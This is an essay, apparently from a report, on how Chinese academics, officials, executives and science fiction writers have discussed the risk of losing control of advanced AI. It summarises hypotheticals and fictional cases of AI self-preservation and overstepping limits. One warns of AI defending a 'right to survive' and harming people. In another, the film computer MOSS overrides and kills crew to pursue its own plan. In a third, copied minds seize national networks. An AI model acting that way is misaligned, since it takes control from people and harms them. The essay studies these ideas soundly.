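Four years after Zhao wrote about the end of humanity, a major approved house was still willing to print him. The Commercial Press, one of China's oldest publishers, released his 155-page book on AI in 2022. Zhou reviewed it in English in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

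### A Marxist and a humanist disagree

Yuan, who teaches at the School of Marxism of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, published his rebuttal in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* in February 2021. He names Zhao, Hawking and Kurzweil as examples of people who worry about AI's power over humanity or expect AI to replace us. He cites Hawking's Beijing speech from Tencent's news site and Harari from the CITIC translation, so academics were now debating material that had circulated among the general public.

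Yuan believes that fear of AI rests on a hidden assumption that machines are people, only more capable. In Marxist theory, people are human because of practice (实践), the purposeful activity by which they change the world and themselves. Yuan says AI has no purposes, creates nothing outside its rules and does not know what it is doing. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go. He concludes that AI is an improved machine, a "machine 2.0", and can neither surpass people in every respect nor rule them.

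Much of this is true of AlphaGo. But the reply to Yu Hai also applies here, because a system can carry out a badly chosen instruction without having purposes in Yuan's sense. Zhao's bomb would be just as necessary for a machine that rewrote its program without knowing what it was doing.

Yuan does accept that the use of AI could be catastrophic. Under capitalism, he writes, companies seek profit and states fight over their interests, and AI weapons combined with nuclear ones could lead humanity to destroy itself. He thinks this is the real reason for Hawking's fear. He expects only small, controllable risks under socialism, and believes this gives China an unmatched advantage. He does not consider that a socialist state would also have to specify a machine's goal correctly, or that its citizens would not be safe from a system that escaped in a capitalist country.

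Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, acknowledged the danger but was optimistic. At the start of *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019) ("Humanism in the Age of AI"), he writes that AI may produce a superintelligence that surpasses people and could dominate, enslave or even wipe them out. He thinks most people contradict themselves by denying that human nature has to change while despairing about AI. He believes people have always improved their minds along with their tools, and from now on must direct their own evolution deliberately. This gives him grounds for hope only if human minds can improve about as fast as machines. Hawking had doubted that they could, saying that slow biological evolution would hold people back.

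### The researchers who wanted to build it

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was both an enthusiast for strong AI and one of the first Chinese researchers to write at length about its dangers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* traces his views to a 2015 article on the "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. Huang saw no fundamental obstacle to building one by copying the brain's structure, and thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but wrote that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils.

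He was just as ambitious at an AI conference in Beijing in May 2017, days before Ke Jie's first game. In the transcript, 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), he calls strong AI the ultimate goal of the field and says that machines could develop a consciousness of their own. Other panellists were less keen, though nobody asked how people would control strong AI. Luo Jiebo of the University of Rochester said AI did not need consciousness and should not have it "unless we want it to wipe out humanity". Chen Baoquan of Shandong University thought too much talk of strong AI might be a waste of time at that stage, and that anyone who wanted to create this "new species" should define it first.

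Four years later Huang did discuss control, in a paper on technical countermeasures to the risks of strong AI. He wrote it with six coauthors, including Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo in 2018, and published it in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Wasil and Durgin quote its claim that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The claim does not address how likely such an explosion is, but "default" implies that engineers would have to act to prevent the catastrophe, which is also Bostrom's view.

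The paper traces the risk to three sources, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* finds a rough Western equivalent for each.

| Source of risk in the 2021 paper | What could go wrong | Western term |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can interpret | People can't check why a system acts as it does | Assurance |
| Unreliable algorithms and hardware | A system fails in conditions its designers did not expect | Robustness |
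| Consciousness that nobody can control | A system pursues aims its designers did not intend | Specification |

As countermeasures, the paper proposes understanding the systems better, aligning and controlling them, and standardising their design, training and data. These are sensible headings, but the details are often confused. The paper uses "consciousness" to mean both a useful ability to learn as people do and the tendency to escape control. It recommends evolutionary algorithms, which produce many variants of a program and keep the best, as a feasible way to give machines human values. A paragraph later it calls this extremely difficult and says the only way is to simulate a whole human brain.

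That last idea is the same as Huang's superbrain, but proposed as a safety measure. A copied brain might well share human values, but people with those values have betrayed and killed one another, and a machine could do so much faster. Copying a brain before anyone understands it would also produce a system that nobody can interpret, which is the first risk on the paper's list.

Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall for his part in building China's internet censorship system, gave a similar warning in 2020. In the passage Wasil and Durgin translate, he writes that AI systems will bring disasters for humanity if they come to defend a "right to survive" and do not hesitate to harm people in doing so. His warning does not depend on the machines hating people. It is good evidence that the subject was politically safe, since few people in China knew more about what the censors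 wanted to stop.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, said at the 2022 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines were about as intelligent as people, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He meant an existing problem, that nobody could reliably predict or explain what neural networks do, and his examples of harm were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. Zhang was also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he had a commercial reason to stress the problem. Even so, his point weakens Zhou Zhihua's 2016 assurance that researchers know what their techniques can do.

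### Zeng Yi and living with superintelligence

Zeng Yi was the lead drafter of the 2019 Beijing AI Principles. Besides the clause on superintelligence, the principles contain one on "optimizing symbiosis" (优化共生) between people and AI, which shows more of his own thinking. Junhua Zhu traces this clause to the traditional Chinese idea of harmony in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (2022), and quotes an interview in which Zeng explained it. Zeng called it short-sighted to design ethical principles only around humans. He said future systems might become self-conscious or moral agents, and people as well as machines would then have to change.

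As a member of a UNESCO expert group, Zeng proposed harmonious symbiosis as a core value for the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved, but others would not accept "harmony" or "a community with a shared future for mankind", a phrase closely associated with Xi Jinping. All 193 member states adopted a text that instead used the phrase "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The objections were to Chinese political vocabulary, and nothing in Junhua Zhu's account suggests that the delegates argued about superintelligence.

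Zeng gave a fuller reason for symbiosis in 2023, when he asked why a superintelligence should treat people kindly if people are unkind to other forms of life. This assumes that it would judge people by their conduct, but the dam builder in Hawking's example never considers how the ants behave. Zeng's argument is stronger if machines learn their values by imitating people, since they might then copy our cruelty. Zeng and Huang both signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Zeng explained his reasons to 沈 (2023) in Wenhui Bao.

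### What the legislature heard

Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a much calmer account in an October 2018 lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The lecture is available in English as Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

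Tan described an "angel camp", which expected AI to bring a fourth industrial revolution, and a "devil camp", which thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and feared it might start a third world war. He joined neither camp, arguing that specialised AI had made great progress but general AI was "still in its starting phase". He said existing systems could recognise faces and win games but were very weak at abstraction and reasoning. One misconception he listed was that robots would rule the world within thirty years and enslave people, and he said such ideas harmed the development of AI.

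This was a fair summary of what most researchers thought about timing in 2018. But Tan also called human-level intelligence in machines the field's "grand ultimate goal" and described the move from specialised to general AI as an inevitable trend. He never said how people would control such a system. If general AI is inevitable, the long wait is a reason to start work on control early, but Tan did not draw this conclusion.

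Most of his advice concerned how China could catch up with the United States, through basic research, home-grown chips and software, and better training. Two of his eight recommendations dealt with risk. He wanted research on legislation and an open, transparent system of supervision, and warned that slow rule-making could hold back China's AI industry. He also asked for studies of AI's effects on national security, jobs, ethics and privacy, and for a regular dialogue between scientists and ethicists. In the same recommendation, he told officials to popularise science and to eliminate the public's "misunderstanding of and panic towards AI".

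Tan thus saw public fear as one of the problems to manage, though he did not hide where it came from. As a foreign example of attention to regulation, he cited the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers had drawn up at a conference in California in 2017. Under the principles, people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI and put strict safety controls on systems that improve themselves. Tan did not mention these clauses, but a legislator who looked up the reference would have found them.

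### How typical these scholars were

Junhua Zhu, a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, made the best available count of Chinese academics' concerns about AI. He searched China's main journal database for "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理) in leading social science journals from 2011 to 2020, discarded irrelevant results and read the remaining 262 papers. Nearly all his search results dated from 2019 and 2020, so his review covers little of the discussion from the years of Urban's essay and AlphaGo. A paper could count toward several concerns.

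| Concern | Papers (of 262) |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 |
| Inequality and discrimination | 95 |
| Threats to human agency | 88 |
| Responsibility for harm | 58 |
| Security | 50 |
| Freedom | 49 |
| Dependence on AI | 42 |
| Unemployment | 41 |
| Legal questions | 39 |
| Transparency | 37 |

Threats to human agency came third, appearing in about a third of the papers. The category includes the singularity, but also whether someone can marry an AI and whether a machine can be a moral agent, so the share of papers about extreme risk must be smaller. The review does not give that share. Authors who wrote about advanced AI disagreed much as Yuan and Zeng did. Some held that ethics must keep humans at the centre, while others argued that Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist traditions make it easier to accept machines as moral agents.

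Superintelligence was therefore a recognised topic for Chinese philosophers and social scientists, though far from the main one. AlphaGo was the most cited individual case, in 28 papers, and authors used it to illustrate the threat to human agency. More papers referred to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics (37) than to the government's 2019 principles (21).

Only seven of the 262 papers had an author from the hard sciences. This count understates scientists' interest, because the search covered only social science journals and one phrase, and would have missed a technical paper like Huang's. But it does suggest that scientists and philosophers seldom wrote together. Philosophers such as Zhao proposed technical devices without engineers to test the idea, and Huang's team wrote vaguely about consciousness, which a philosopher might have corrected.

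The papers also criticised foreign companies much more often than Chinese ones. Google was cited as an example of unethical AI in 41 papers and Facebook in 32, compared with eight for ByteDance and five for Baidu. Very few papers discussed the government's use of facial recognition. Junhua Zhu could not tell whether authors avoided these subjects or journals rejected papers about them. Either way, it was safer for a scholar to write about superintelligence than about police cameras, because an essay on superintelligence did not have to criticise anyone in China.

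## Technology executives who dismissed the risk

Robin Li, co-founder and head of the search company Baidu, heard Elon Musk and Bill Gates make the case for worrying about AI at a breakfast session he hosted at the Boao Forum on 29 March 2015. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy and containing it safely is very difficult. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence*, a page by a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quotes Musk's view that safety deserved "vastly more effort" than advancing AI. Gates agreed that the risk was serious and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015) reported the nuclear comparison on China Daily's website the same day.

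Earlier that month, Li had proposed a "China Brain" project, in which the government, and the army in particular, would help make China a world leader in AI, the South China Morning Post reported. Other well-known figures in Chinese technology told the public more directly that machines would not take over, or that something else mattered more.

| Argument | Who made it, and when |
|---|---|
| Today's AI is too limited | Andrew Ng of Baidu, 2015–2017 |
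| Machines lack consciousness, feelings or values | Ng, 2017; Jack Ma of Alibaba, 2018 and 2019 |
| People control the tools they make | Jack Ma, 2019 |
| Jobs, the economy or data matter more | Ng, 2015–2017; Kai-Fu Lee of Sinovation Ventures, 2017 |

Li and Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, are not in the table because they did not reject the danger outright. In 2018 both spoke of making AI "controllable", a word with several meanings.

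### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught machine learning at Stanford and helped create the Google Brain project before he became Baidu's chief scientist in 2014. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, a Quora answer that HuffPost republished, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, adding, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He used the line again in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, the day AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he admitted evil superintelligence might become real some day.

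Ng gave his reasons in a Fortune interview, *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world* (Harris, 2015), which Fortune China (2016) published in Chinese the following February. He said that AI was far less advanced than people imagined and that all the value it created came from supervised learning. A supervised system studies examples with known answers and then predicts the answer for a new case, such as whether an email is spam or a user will click on an advertisement. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" from such work to the dangers Musk and Hawking described.

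Ng was right about the systems he had in mind, such as spam filters, which have no means of resisting their owners. But his argument is about timing, and his comparison with worrying about overpopulation on Mars also assumes that nobody can usefully prepare. A contributor to the 2015 forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is "unfriendly AI") objected that Ng had chosen a problem that would obviously be absurd to work on now. In *Human Compatible*, Russell answers that a better comparison would be planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Ng offered a view on how long it would take to build a superintelligence, but not on how long people would need to learn to control one. If building it takes forty years and learning to control it takes thirty, they can wait ten years at most before starting.

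His view of AI as a set of separate prediction tools is also outdated, since a single chatbot can now translate, write programs and discuss philosophy.

By March 2017 Ng was also basing his argument on consciousness. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that there was "no clear path" to sentient AI and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years. That may be true, but an estimate for sentience does not help predict when a system might become hard to control.

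### Jack Ma's chips and hearts

Jack Ma also reassured people mainly by saying that machines lack something human. He spoke at the first World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in September 2018, and Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* reproduces his speech with several others. He said that machines have only chips while people have hearts, a pun in Chinese because both words (芯 and 心) are pronounced *xin*. He also said that machines would never have values, dreams or love. He thought people should instead fear that human wisdom would stop growing.

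In the same speech, however, he said that anyone inventing the computer should have expected it to become smarter than people. He preferred the term "machine intelligence" to the usual Chinese term for AI, "man-made intelligence" (人工智能), which he thought made humans sound too important. He said people should learn to respect and stand in awe of machine intelligence, and that machines should think in their own way instead of copying the brain.

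Jack Ma conceded most of Bostrom's premises. He described machines as cleverer than people, reasoning in unfamiliar ways and having no values or love, which sounds a lot like Turry, the AI in Tim Urban's story. Ma took their lack of a heart as proof that people would keep their special place, but for anyone worried about loss of control, it is a large part of the problem.

He also argued against excessive caution. Early aircraft often crashed, he said, but nobody abolished the aviation industry or regulated it like the railways. This is a good argument about driverless cars, which he went on to discuss, but a weaker one about extreme risk. Engineers made flying safer by studying crashes and trying again, and people who had permanently lost control of a superintelligence could not do that.

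### What "controllable" meant

Pony Ma came closest to raising the question of control. At the same conference, he said AI might become a "master key" (万能钥匙) that released the potential of every earlier technology, and that it might also bring unprecedented challenges. He then asked AI developers around the world four questions, each built on a Chinese word beginning with 可 ("able to be").

He first asked whether AI could be knowable (可知), with algorithms people can understand and explain. On making AI controllable (可控), he asked how to prevent it from harming the interests of individuals or humanity as a whole, and whether particular people must still take responsibility for its decisions. He wanted AI to be available (可用) to as many people as possible, and reliable (可靠), meaning it could repair its own flaws quickly enough to stay safe and stable.

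Pony Ma's "controllable" is broader than the national control over technology that the word often implied in official speeches, because harm to humanity as a whole could include extinction. But his only examples of harm were criminals who used AI to hide computer viruses and target their frauds more accurately. He did not ask whether people could switch a system off or correct its goal. Responsibility is different from control, since a court can hold a developer responsible for a system that nobody can stop. His fourth question might make control harder because, taken literally, it calls for AI that changes its own code. Zhao Tingyang, writing the same year, wanted to prevent this with a self-destruct device.

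Still, he put these to an audience of officials and investors as open questions, which makes him a partial exception among the executives. Kai-Fu Lee is another, if CGTN was right that he told the 2017 conference in Beijing that AI might destroy humanity in the distant future.

Robin Li made "safe and controllable" (安全可控) the highest of four ethical principles for AI companies, but did not define it. Another of his principles was that AI should help people learn and grow, not replace or surpass them. *Baidu's Robin Li* (Chen, 2018) reports that he had told an industry forum a month earlier that Baidu wanted "to make machines think like humans", while admitting that this was still far off. He never explained what would keep such machines from surpassing people. Another speaker in Shanghai, Liu Qingfeng of the speech recognition company iFlytek, hoped for a breakthrough that would turn specialised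 AI into general AI.

### Jack Ma debates Musk

The following year's conference opened on 29 August 2019 with a conversation of about 45 minutes between Jack Ma and Musk, which the organisers livestreamed. CGTN (2019) noted that Chinese media and internet users called it the "clash between the two Mas", because Musk's name in Chinese is Masike.

*Jack Ma and Elon Musk talk AI in Shanghai* (He and He, 2019) reports that Musk said people mistakenly pictured advanced AI as a smart human, when it would be "vastly smarter". Musk thought many AI researchers overrated their own intelligence and so could not imagine anything beyond it. *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans* (Boreham and Ding) reports that he cited the chess computer Deep Blue, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. He also pointed to video games, which had progressed from two rectangles and a square in *Pong* to realistic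 worlds with millions of players. He said computers would surpass people "in every single way, guaranteed".

Jack Ma replied that machines could not possibly control people, and that people could never create anything smarter than themselves. Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) quotes his reasoning that computers were "clever", which came from knowledge, while people were "smart", which came from experience. He had seen people make computers but had never seen a computer make a person. He thought calling machines smarter because AlphaGo had won at Go was as stupid as racing a car on foot. He said people who worried too much had college smartness, while "street smart" people like him were not scared. Musk said this sounded "like famous last words".

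GeekWire reported that when Jack Ma said 99.99% of human predictions about the future had been wrong, Musk joked, "Including that one?" Ma's low opinion of predictions also applies to his own prediction that machines would never take control.

Neither man argued especially well. Better graphics in games do not show that machines will outthink people, and a guarantee needs reasons to support it. Most importantly, Musk did not explain why a smarter machine might harm anyone. He asked what people should do about machines so much smarter than they are and answered, "I'm not sure. I hope they're nice." This suggests that the danger depends on the machine's temperament, whereas Hawking had identified it as competence in pursuit of the wrong goal. Musk's practical suggestion was that people who could not beat AI should join it through Neuralink, his company that develops links between brains and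 computers.

Jack Ma's distinction between cleverness and smartness also does not settle the matter, because the self-taught version of AlphaGo had learned from its own games, which is a form of experience. His analogy to a car, which outruns people, overlooks that a driver steers it, whereas people give a planning system a goal and let it choose the steps. A machine would not need to be able to make a person in order to defeat one, just as a virus does not. His point about AlphaGo was stronger, since researchers had already stressed its narrowness in 2016.

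### What Chinese viewers made of it

The conversation spread widely on social media, but much of the reaction was about the two men. RADII (2019) found that many Weibo users commented on how nervous Musk looked, and that one said the pair were "not on the same wavelength". Sina Technology, a news service, wrote on Weibo that the opening had been "a bit cold". BusinessLIVE's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma offer the same old, same old* (2019) carried Reuters interviews with disappointed audience members, one of whom complained that Musk had said it all "millions of times before, and Jack Ma was just being Jack Ma".

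The news portal Phoenix asked whose side internet users were on and quoted five Weibo comments. Two mocked Jack Ma's forecast that AI would let people work four hours a day, three days a week. One asked what had happened to the "blessing" of 996, the schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, that Ma had praised earlier that year. The other asked whether people were supposed to live on the northwest wind (an idiom for going hungry) the rest of the time. A third user thought Ma had met someone better than him at both boasting and getting things done. A fourth said that rich people are right whatever they say. Only the fifth addressed the substance, contrasting a man who succeeds in the present with one who thinks about human civilisation.

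An editor selected the five comments, so they cannot show which side most viewers took, but they suggest that viewers found it easier to form an opinion on a proposal about working hours than on a claim about superintelligence. Bloomberg's *The Time a Jet-Lagged Musk Made Alibaba’s Jack Ma Sound Grounded* described Ma as seeming more reasonable than Musk, partly because Musk kept trailing off.

State media gave both views. Xinhua's *Jack Ma comments on AI era in a dialogue with Elon Musk* (2019) led with Ma's "rosy picture" of AI, but CGTN printed Musk's guarantee and ended by calling the technology "fascinating yet dangerous". The live stream of the dialogue is better evidence of tolerance than either article. Censors had apparently kept Ke Jie's game against AlphaGo off live video two years earlier. TechNode (2019) described the conference as government-led, yet its organisers let Musk,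 who was famous for warning about AI, say live that machines would surpass everyone watching.

### Jobs, data and the economy

Ng and Lee saw dangers in AI but thought people were afraid of the wrong ones. At a conference in early 2015, Ng named widespread unemployment as the worst case, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). Two years later he complained that hype about evil AI helped "whitewash" the loss of jobs. Lee, who had asked Hawking about companies' use of personal data, wrote in the New York Times in June 2017 that the greatest threats from AI were economic imbalance and a shift in global power. *Science & Technology Review* reported his article to Chinese readers under a headline about whether AI would threaten humanity.

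The executives had good reason to want more attention for problems that were already visible, but unemployment does not make loss of control less likely, and a country can study both. Ng's complaint would carry more weight with evidence that warnings about superintelligence had drawn money or attention away from workers. The executives also did not agree on what the public should worry about instead. Li and Jack Ma were not very worried about jobs. Li told the 2018 conference that new industries would replace lost work, though companies that failed to adopt AI would close.

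### Judgement, business and politics

Ng's view most likely reflected his sincere technical judgement. He knew the technology well and said much the same thing to American audiences, who had little interest in Chinese policy. Zhou Zhihua, a university researcher, agreed with him about the limits of AI. This explanation fits Jack Ma less well, because he was more certain than Ng despite telling Musk that he was "not a tech guy".

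All five men had a commercial interest in AI, which may have influenced their arguments. In a 2018 speech, for example, Jack Ma told the officials present that governments should look after road safety and let the market decide whether taxi drivers kept their work, and he warned that protecting backward industries often destroys innovation. Public fear of AI would have been bad for Alibaba. But Musk also had companies that depended on AI, and he still issued warnings. Ng and Lee said that AI would put people out of work, which was unlikely to calm the public but did advertise how powerful the product was.

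State plans gave the speakers in Shanghai another reason to sound positive. Li Qiang, the city's Party secretary, had read out a letter of congratulation from Xi Jinping that morning, and several executives greeted him by title before they began. Robin Li's highest principle also resembled the call for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in the government's 2017 plan. However, Ng had been making his case for two years before that plan. Musk's invitation shows that officials did not insist on reassurance from everyone, at least not from a useful foreign guest. Bloomberg saw the invitation as a signal to Washington during the trade war. A Chinese executive might have had less freedom to say what Musk said, though the speeches don't prove this.

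Western technology leaders often said similar things, so there is less need for a specifically Chinese explanation. In July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg called people who feared AI "pretty irresponsible". Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Musk replied by calling Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject "limited". According to the forum thread about Ng, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, agreed with Musk that human-level AI would raise important issues, but thought it was not near and that people should discuss the risk without acting on it yet. None of the five executives in China campaigned about the danger as Musk did, but neither did most American executives.

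Robin Li kept the same position after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023 he told a conference in Tianjin that the greatest danger for humanity was stagnation, not the uncertainty that innovation brings (China Daily, *Baidu CEO*, 2023). When an interviewer at a Dubai summit in February 2025 asked what worried him about AI, he talked about the risk of accidents with Baidu's driverless taxis, according to the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通.

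## Loss of control in science fiction, games and online video

Far more Chinese people saw a story about a machine disobeying humans at the cinema than attended the conferences where Robin Li and Jack Ma spoke. *The Wandering Earth* (流浪地球), in which a space station's computer decides to abandon the planet, opened on 5 February 2019 and took about 4.66 billion yuan in China. At roughly 45 yuan a ticket, that is about 100 million admissions, compared with the 60 million Chinese viewers Google claimed for AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol. Obieg's *Space Technology and Chinese Science Non-Fiction* ranked the film as the second highest-grossing in Chinese history at the time.

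The film is loosely based on a story Liu Cixin published in 2000. Liu is China's most famous science fiction writer, best known for the *Three-Body* trilogy about an alien invasion. His own stated opinions on AI were less dramatic than the film.

### Liu Cixin on wheat and machines

On 31 October 2018, the day of the Politburo's study session on AI, the Global Times website reported a talk by Liu at a private event held by IDG Capital, an investment firm that had given him the title "chief imagination officer". Liu said that if people worried about being ruled by something they had created, this might already have happened in ancient times. He took his example from Harari's *Sapiens*, which suggests that wheat domesticated people. Farmers water and weed it so that it can multiply, and they never notice that it controls them. Liu said AI's control over people might already have "quietly begun".

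The site put this remark in its headline, but Liu also told the audience that true AI was still far away. He thought passing the Turing test was not enough, because a truly intelligent machine could pass it but would pretend to fail. Jiang Xiaoyuan had imagined the same trick in 2015. Liu was not impressed that AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie either, and said he would call a program intelligent if it lost, flew into a rage and hit Ke on the head with the board.

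The joke uses emotion as a test of intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Liu's first example, wheat. Liu thought wheat had come to control people, although it has no feelings or plans. By the same reasoning, people could lose control to a system that shows no emotion.

Liu thought the public worried too much about losing jobs to machines. Most people feared that mass unemployment would lead to riots, in which people would smash computers as the Luddites had smashed looms. He considered this survivable because history was full of such unrest. He was more afraid of the supposedly happy outcome, in which machines do most of the work and everyone lives in comfort. He did not fully explain why, but suggested that a civilisation that no longer had to think about survival might end in disaster. He also found it frightening that machines were taking over data analysis in basic research. His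 worry was closer to Harari's than to Bostrom's, because it was about people giving up control gradually and willingly.

He returned to the subject several times. On 8 November 2018, in a speech in the United States accepting an award named after the writer Arthur C. Clarke, he said that imagination might be humanity's only advantage once AI was more intelligent than people. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, reposted the speech. In an interview during the Covid-19 pandemic, excerpted in NewPages' *At Chinese Literature Today*, he named AI smarter than humans as a crisis that people should anticipate. At a forum whose transcript appeared in Science Writing Review (2026), he was still describing a gradual takeover, in which people would first hand over repetitive tasks and AI would then gradually move into more important decisions.

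### MOSS and the ark

In *The Wandering Earth*, the Sun is about to swallow the Earth, and a world government has built 10,000 giant engines to push the planet to another star. A computer called MOSS runs the space station that guides the Earth. As the Earth passes Jupiter, a surge in Jupiter's gravity causes earthquakes that disable many of the engines, and the Earth begins to fall towards Jupiter. MOSS concludes that the Earth is lost and prepares to leave, using the station as an ark from which humanity and other life could start again elsewhere.

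Liu Peiqiang, a Chinese astronaut on board, breaks out of the hibernation that MOSS has forced on him. The station's automatic defences kill his Russian colleague, and MOSS rejects his attempts to override the evacuation. His son, on the ground, plans to ignite the mixture of gases between the two planets so that the explosion pushes the Earth clear. MOSS doubts that it will work. Liu Peiqiang disables the computer by starting a fire, then flies the station into the engine's flame, which kills him but sets off the explosion that saves the Earth.

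MOSS leaves the people on Earth to die, but it does so without hatred and in pursuit of an aim most people share, the preservation of human civilisation. It tells the astronaut that it is not deserting but carrying out a plan the government has approved. Liu Cixin had discussed a similar conflict in his talk the previous October. He said that humanity's two ultimate goals, the survival of its civilisation and the happiness of each person, sometimes conflicted, and that people had not worked out which they wanted. Engineers could hardly give a machine the right goal while people disagreed about it.

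MOSS therefore illustrates the problem of a badly chosen goal better than the *Terminator* films do. It is a less clear case of lost control because, although the astronaut cannot stop the computer, his government authorised the ark. The ending is also reassuring, since one man with a fire can defeat MOSS. The computer is in one place and has not copied itself elsewhere, although Gu Xianfeng had raised the possibility of such copying with his comparison to Bitcoin. Near the end, MOSS remarks that it is a luxury to expect people to stay rational forever. Since the irrational choice saves the world, a viewer could easily conclude that courage beats calculation. A commentary in the Party newspaper People's Daily praised the film for showing mankind changing its destiny together, a theme that has little to do with AI.

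MOSS, the film's disobedient computer, does not appear in Liu Cixin's original story. The director, Guo Fan, has said that *Terminator 2* inspired him to make science fiction films. MOSS's disobedience evidently did not prevent official support for the film. The state-owned China Film Group was a main producer, and regulators approved the project in July 2016. The film later won the Golden Rooster, a national award, for best picture.

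A prequel opened on 22 January 2023, three weeks after the end of the period. It gives MOSS a much larger and more threatening part. In a scene during the credits, the computer claims responsibility for several of the disasters in the story. The makers did not choose the subject because of ChatGPT, which was released more than a year after filming began in October 2021.

### Robots, bricks and a war between carbon and iron

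Chinese writers had imagined dangerous machines long before Urban's essay reached WeChat. Wang Jinkang published "Song of Life" (生命之歌) in the magazine Science Fiction World in 1995. In the story, a scientist discovers that the will to survive is encoded in DNA and gives that will to a robot boy. He then halts the boy's mental development because he fears that robots with this instinct will displace people. Bostrom argues that a robot could resist being switched off even without such an instinct.

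Xiao Xinghan, a novelist from Chongqing, began his series *The War of Carbon and Iron* (碳铁之战) in 2011 with *Ultimate Loss of Control* (终极失控). Carbon stands for humanity and iron for machines. In an account of his career in Science and Technology Daily (2025), he says the series had grown to seven works and more than 1.5 million characters. He had given up science fiction until the success of *The Three-Body Problem* in 2008 convinced him that it could find readers. Most of the science fiction he knew was Western, and it took him a long time to work out how Chinese people would think and speak in such a story. His series is evidence of a Chinese writer's sustained interest in loss of control before 2014, though he was working from Western examples.

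By about 2020 there were enough AI stories to fill anthologies. Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* describes one called *Artificial Gods*, published by New Star Press, with 14 stories by 12 Chinese writers. The stories all concern people's relationship with AI and worries about a future with it. The AI is a powerful destroyer in some and an innocent creature in others.

The technology in these stories also changed. In the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions Report*, the researcher Sanfeng discusses the decline of symbolicism, the approach to AI that gives a machine a logical system of rules. Asimov's robots have rules of this kind, and his plots often depend on how the rules conflict. A writer whose machine learns from data cannot use such conflicts as easily, because nobody wrote down what the machine is supposed to do. Such a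 machine is closer to the models that Huang Tiejun's team described in 2021, which nobody can interpret.

Some dark science fiction featuring AI is not about losing control. Han Song, whom ChinaFile's *The Fantastic Truth About China* counts among the "three generals" of the genre with Liu Cixin and Wang Jinkang, published "Regenerated Bricks" in a literary magazine in December 2010. In the story, as summarised in *After 1989* (Song 2015), builders recycle the ruins of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, including human remains, into bricks that have artificial intelligence. The bricks are a huge success and people use them to build colonies on other planets, but the whispers and weeping of the dead go with them. The bricks do what people want, and the horror comes from people's willingness to build with human remains.

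*AI 2041*, published in English in 2021 and in Chinese in 2022, combines ten stories by Chen Qiufan with commentary by Kai-Fu Lee. Lee limited the stories to technology he thought had at least an 80% chance of existing within twenty years, which left little room for superintelligence. In the most violent story, the danger comes from a physicist who wants revenge and sends out swarms of killer drones that obey him. Lee had taken much the same approach at the 2017 conference in Beijing, where he turned from superintelligence, which Hawking had raised, to nearer problems.

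### A novel that stayed online

Liu Cixin wrote his first long novel, *China 2185*, in early 1989, when he was a computer engineer at a power plant in Shanxi. He finished it before the army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square that June. The opening, available in English as *A translation of the prologue from „China 2185“ by Liu Cixin* (2019), is set in the same square. A young engineer bribes the old caretaker of Mao Zedong's mausoleum with a bottle of liquor and scans the dead leader's brain, molecule by molecule. He has already scanned five others. In a computer simulation, scanned milk had turned sour after three days, and he wants to find out what a scanned brain will do.

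The minds come alive in the computer network, and one of them copies itself millions of times. The copies set up a republic that, Song notes, lasts 850 years by their own reckoning but only two hours in the outside world. They would have to live nearly four million times as fast as everyone else. They take over the country's networks and bring China to the brink of nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The government can end the republic only by shutting down the entire network.

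The minds in the novel are copies of people, so they are a borderline case of AI, but their speed and spread anticipate the later argument about superintelligence. The novel also raises a problem for Huang Tiejun's proposal to copy a human brain, because the rebel mind becomes dangerous with its human values intact. That mind was copied from an ordinary old man, while Mao's copy talks calmly to the country's young woman leader and tells her that immortality is futile.

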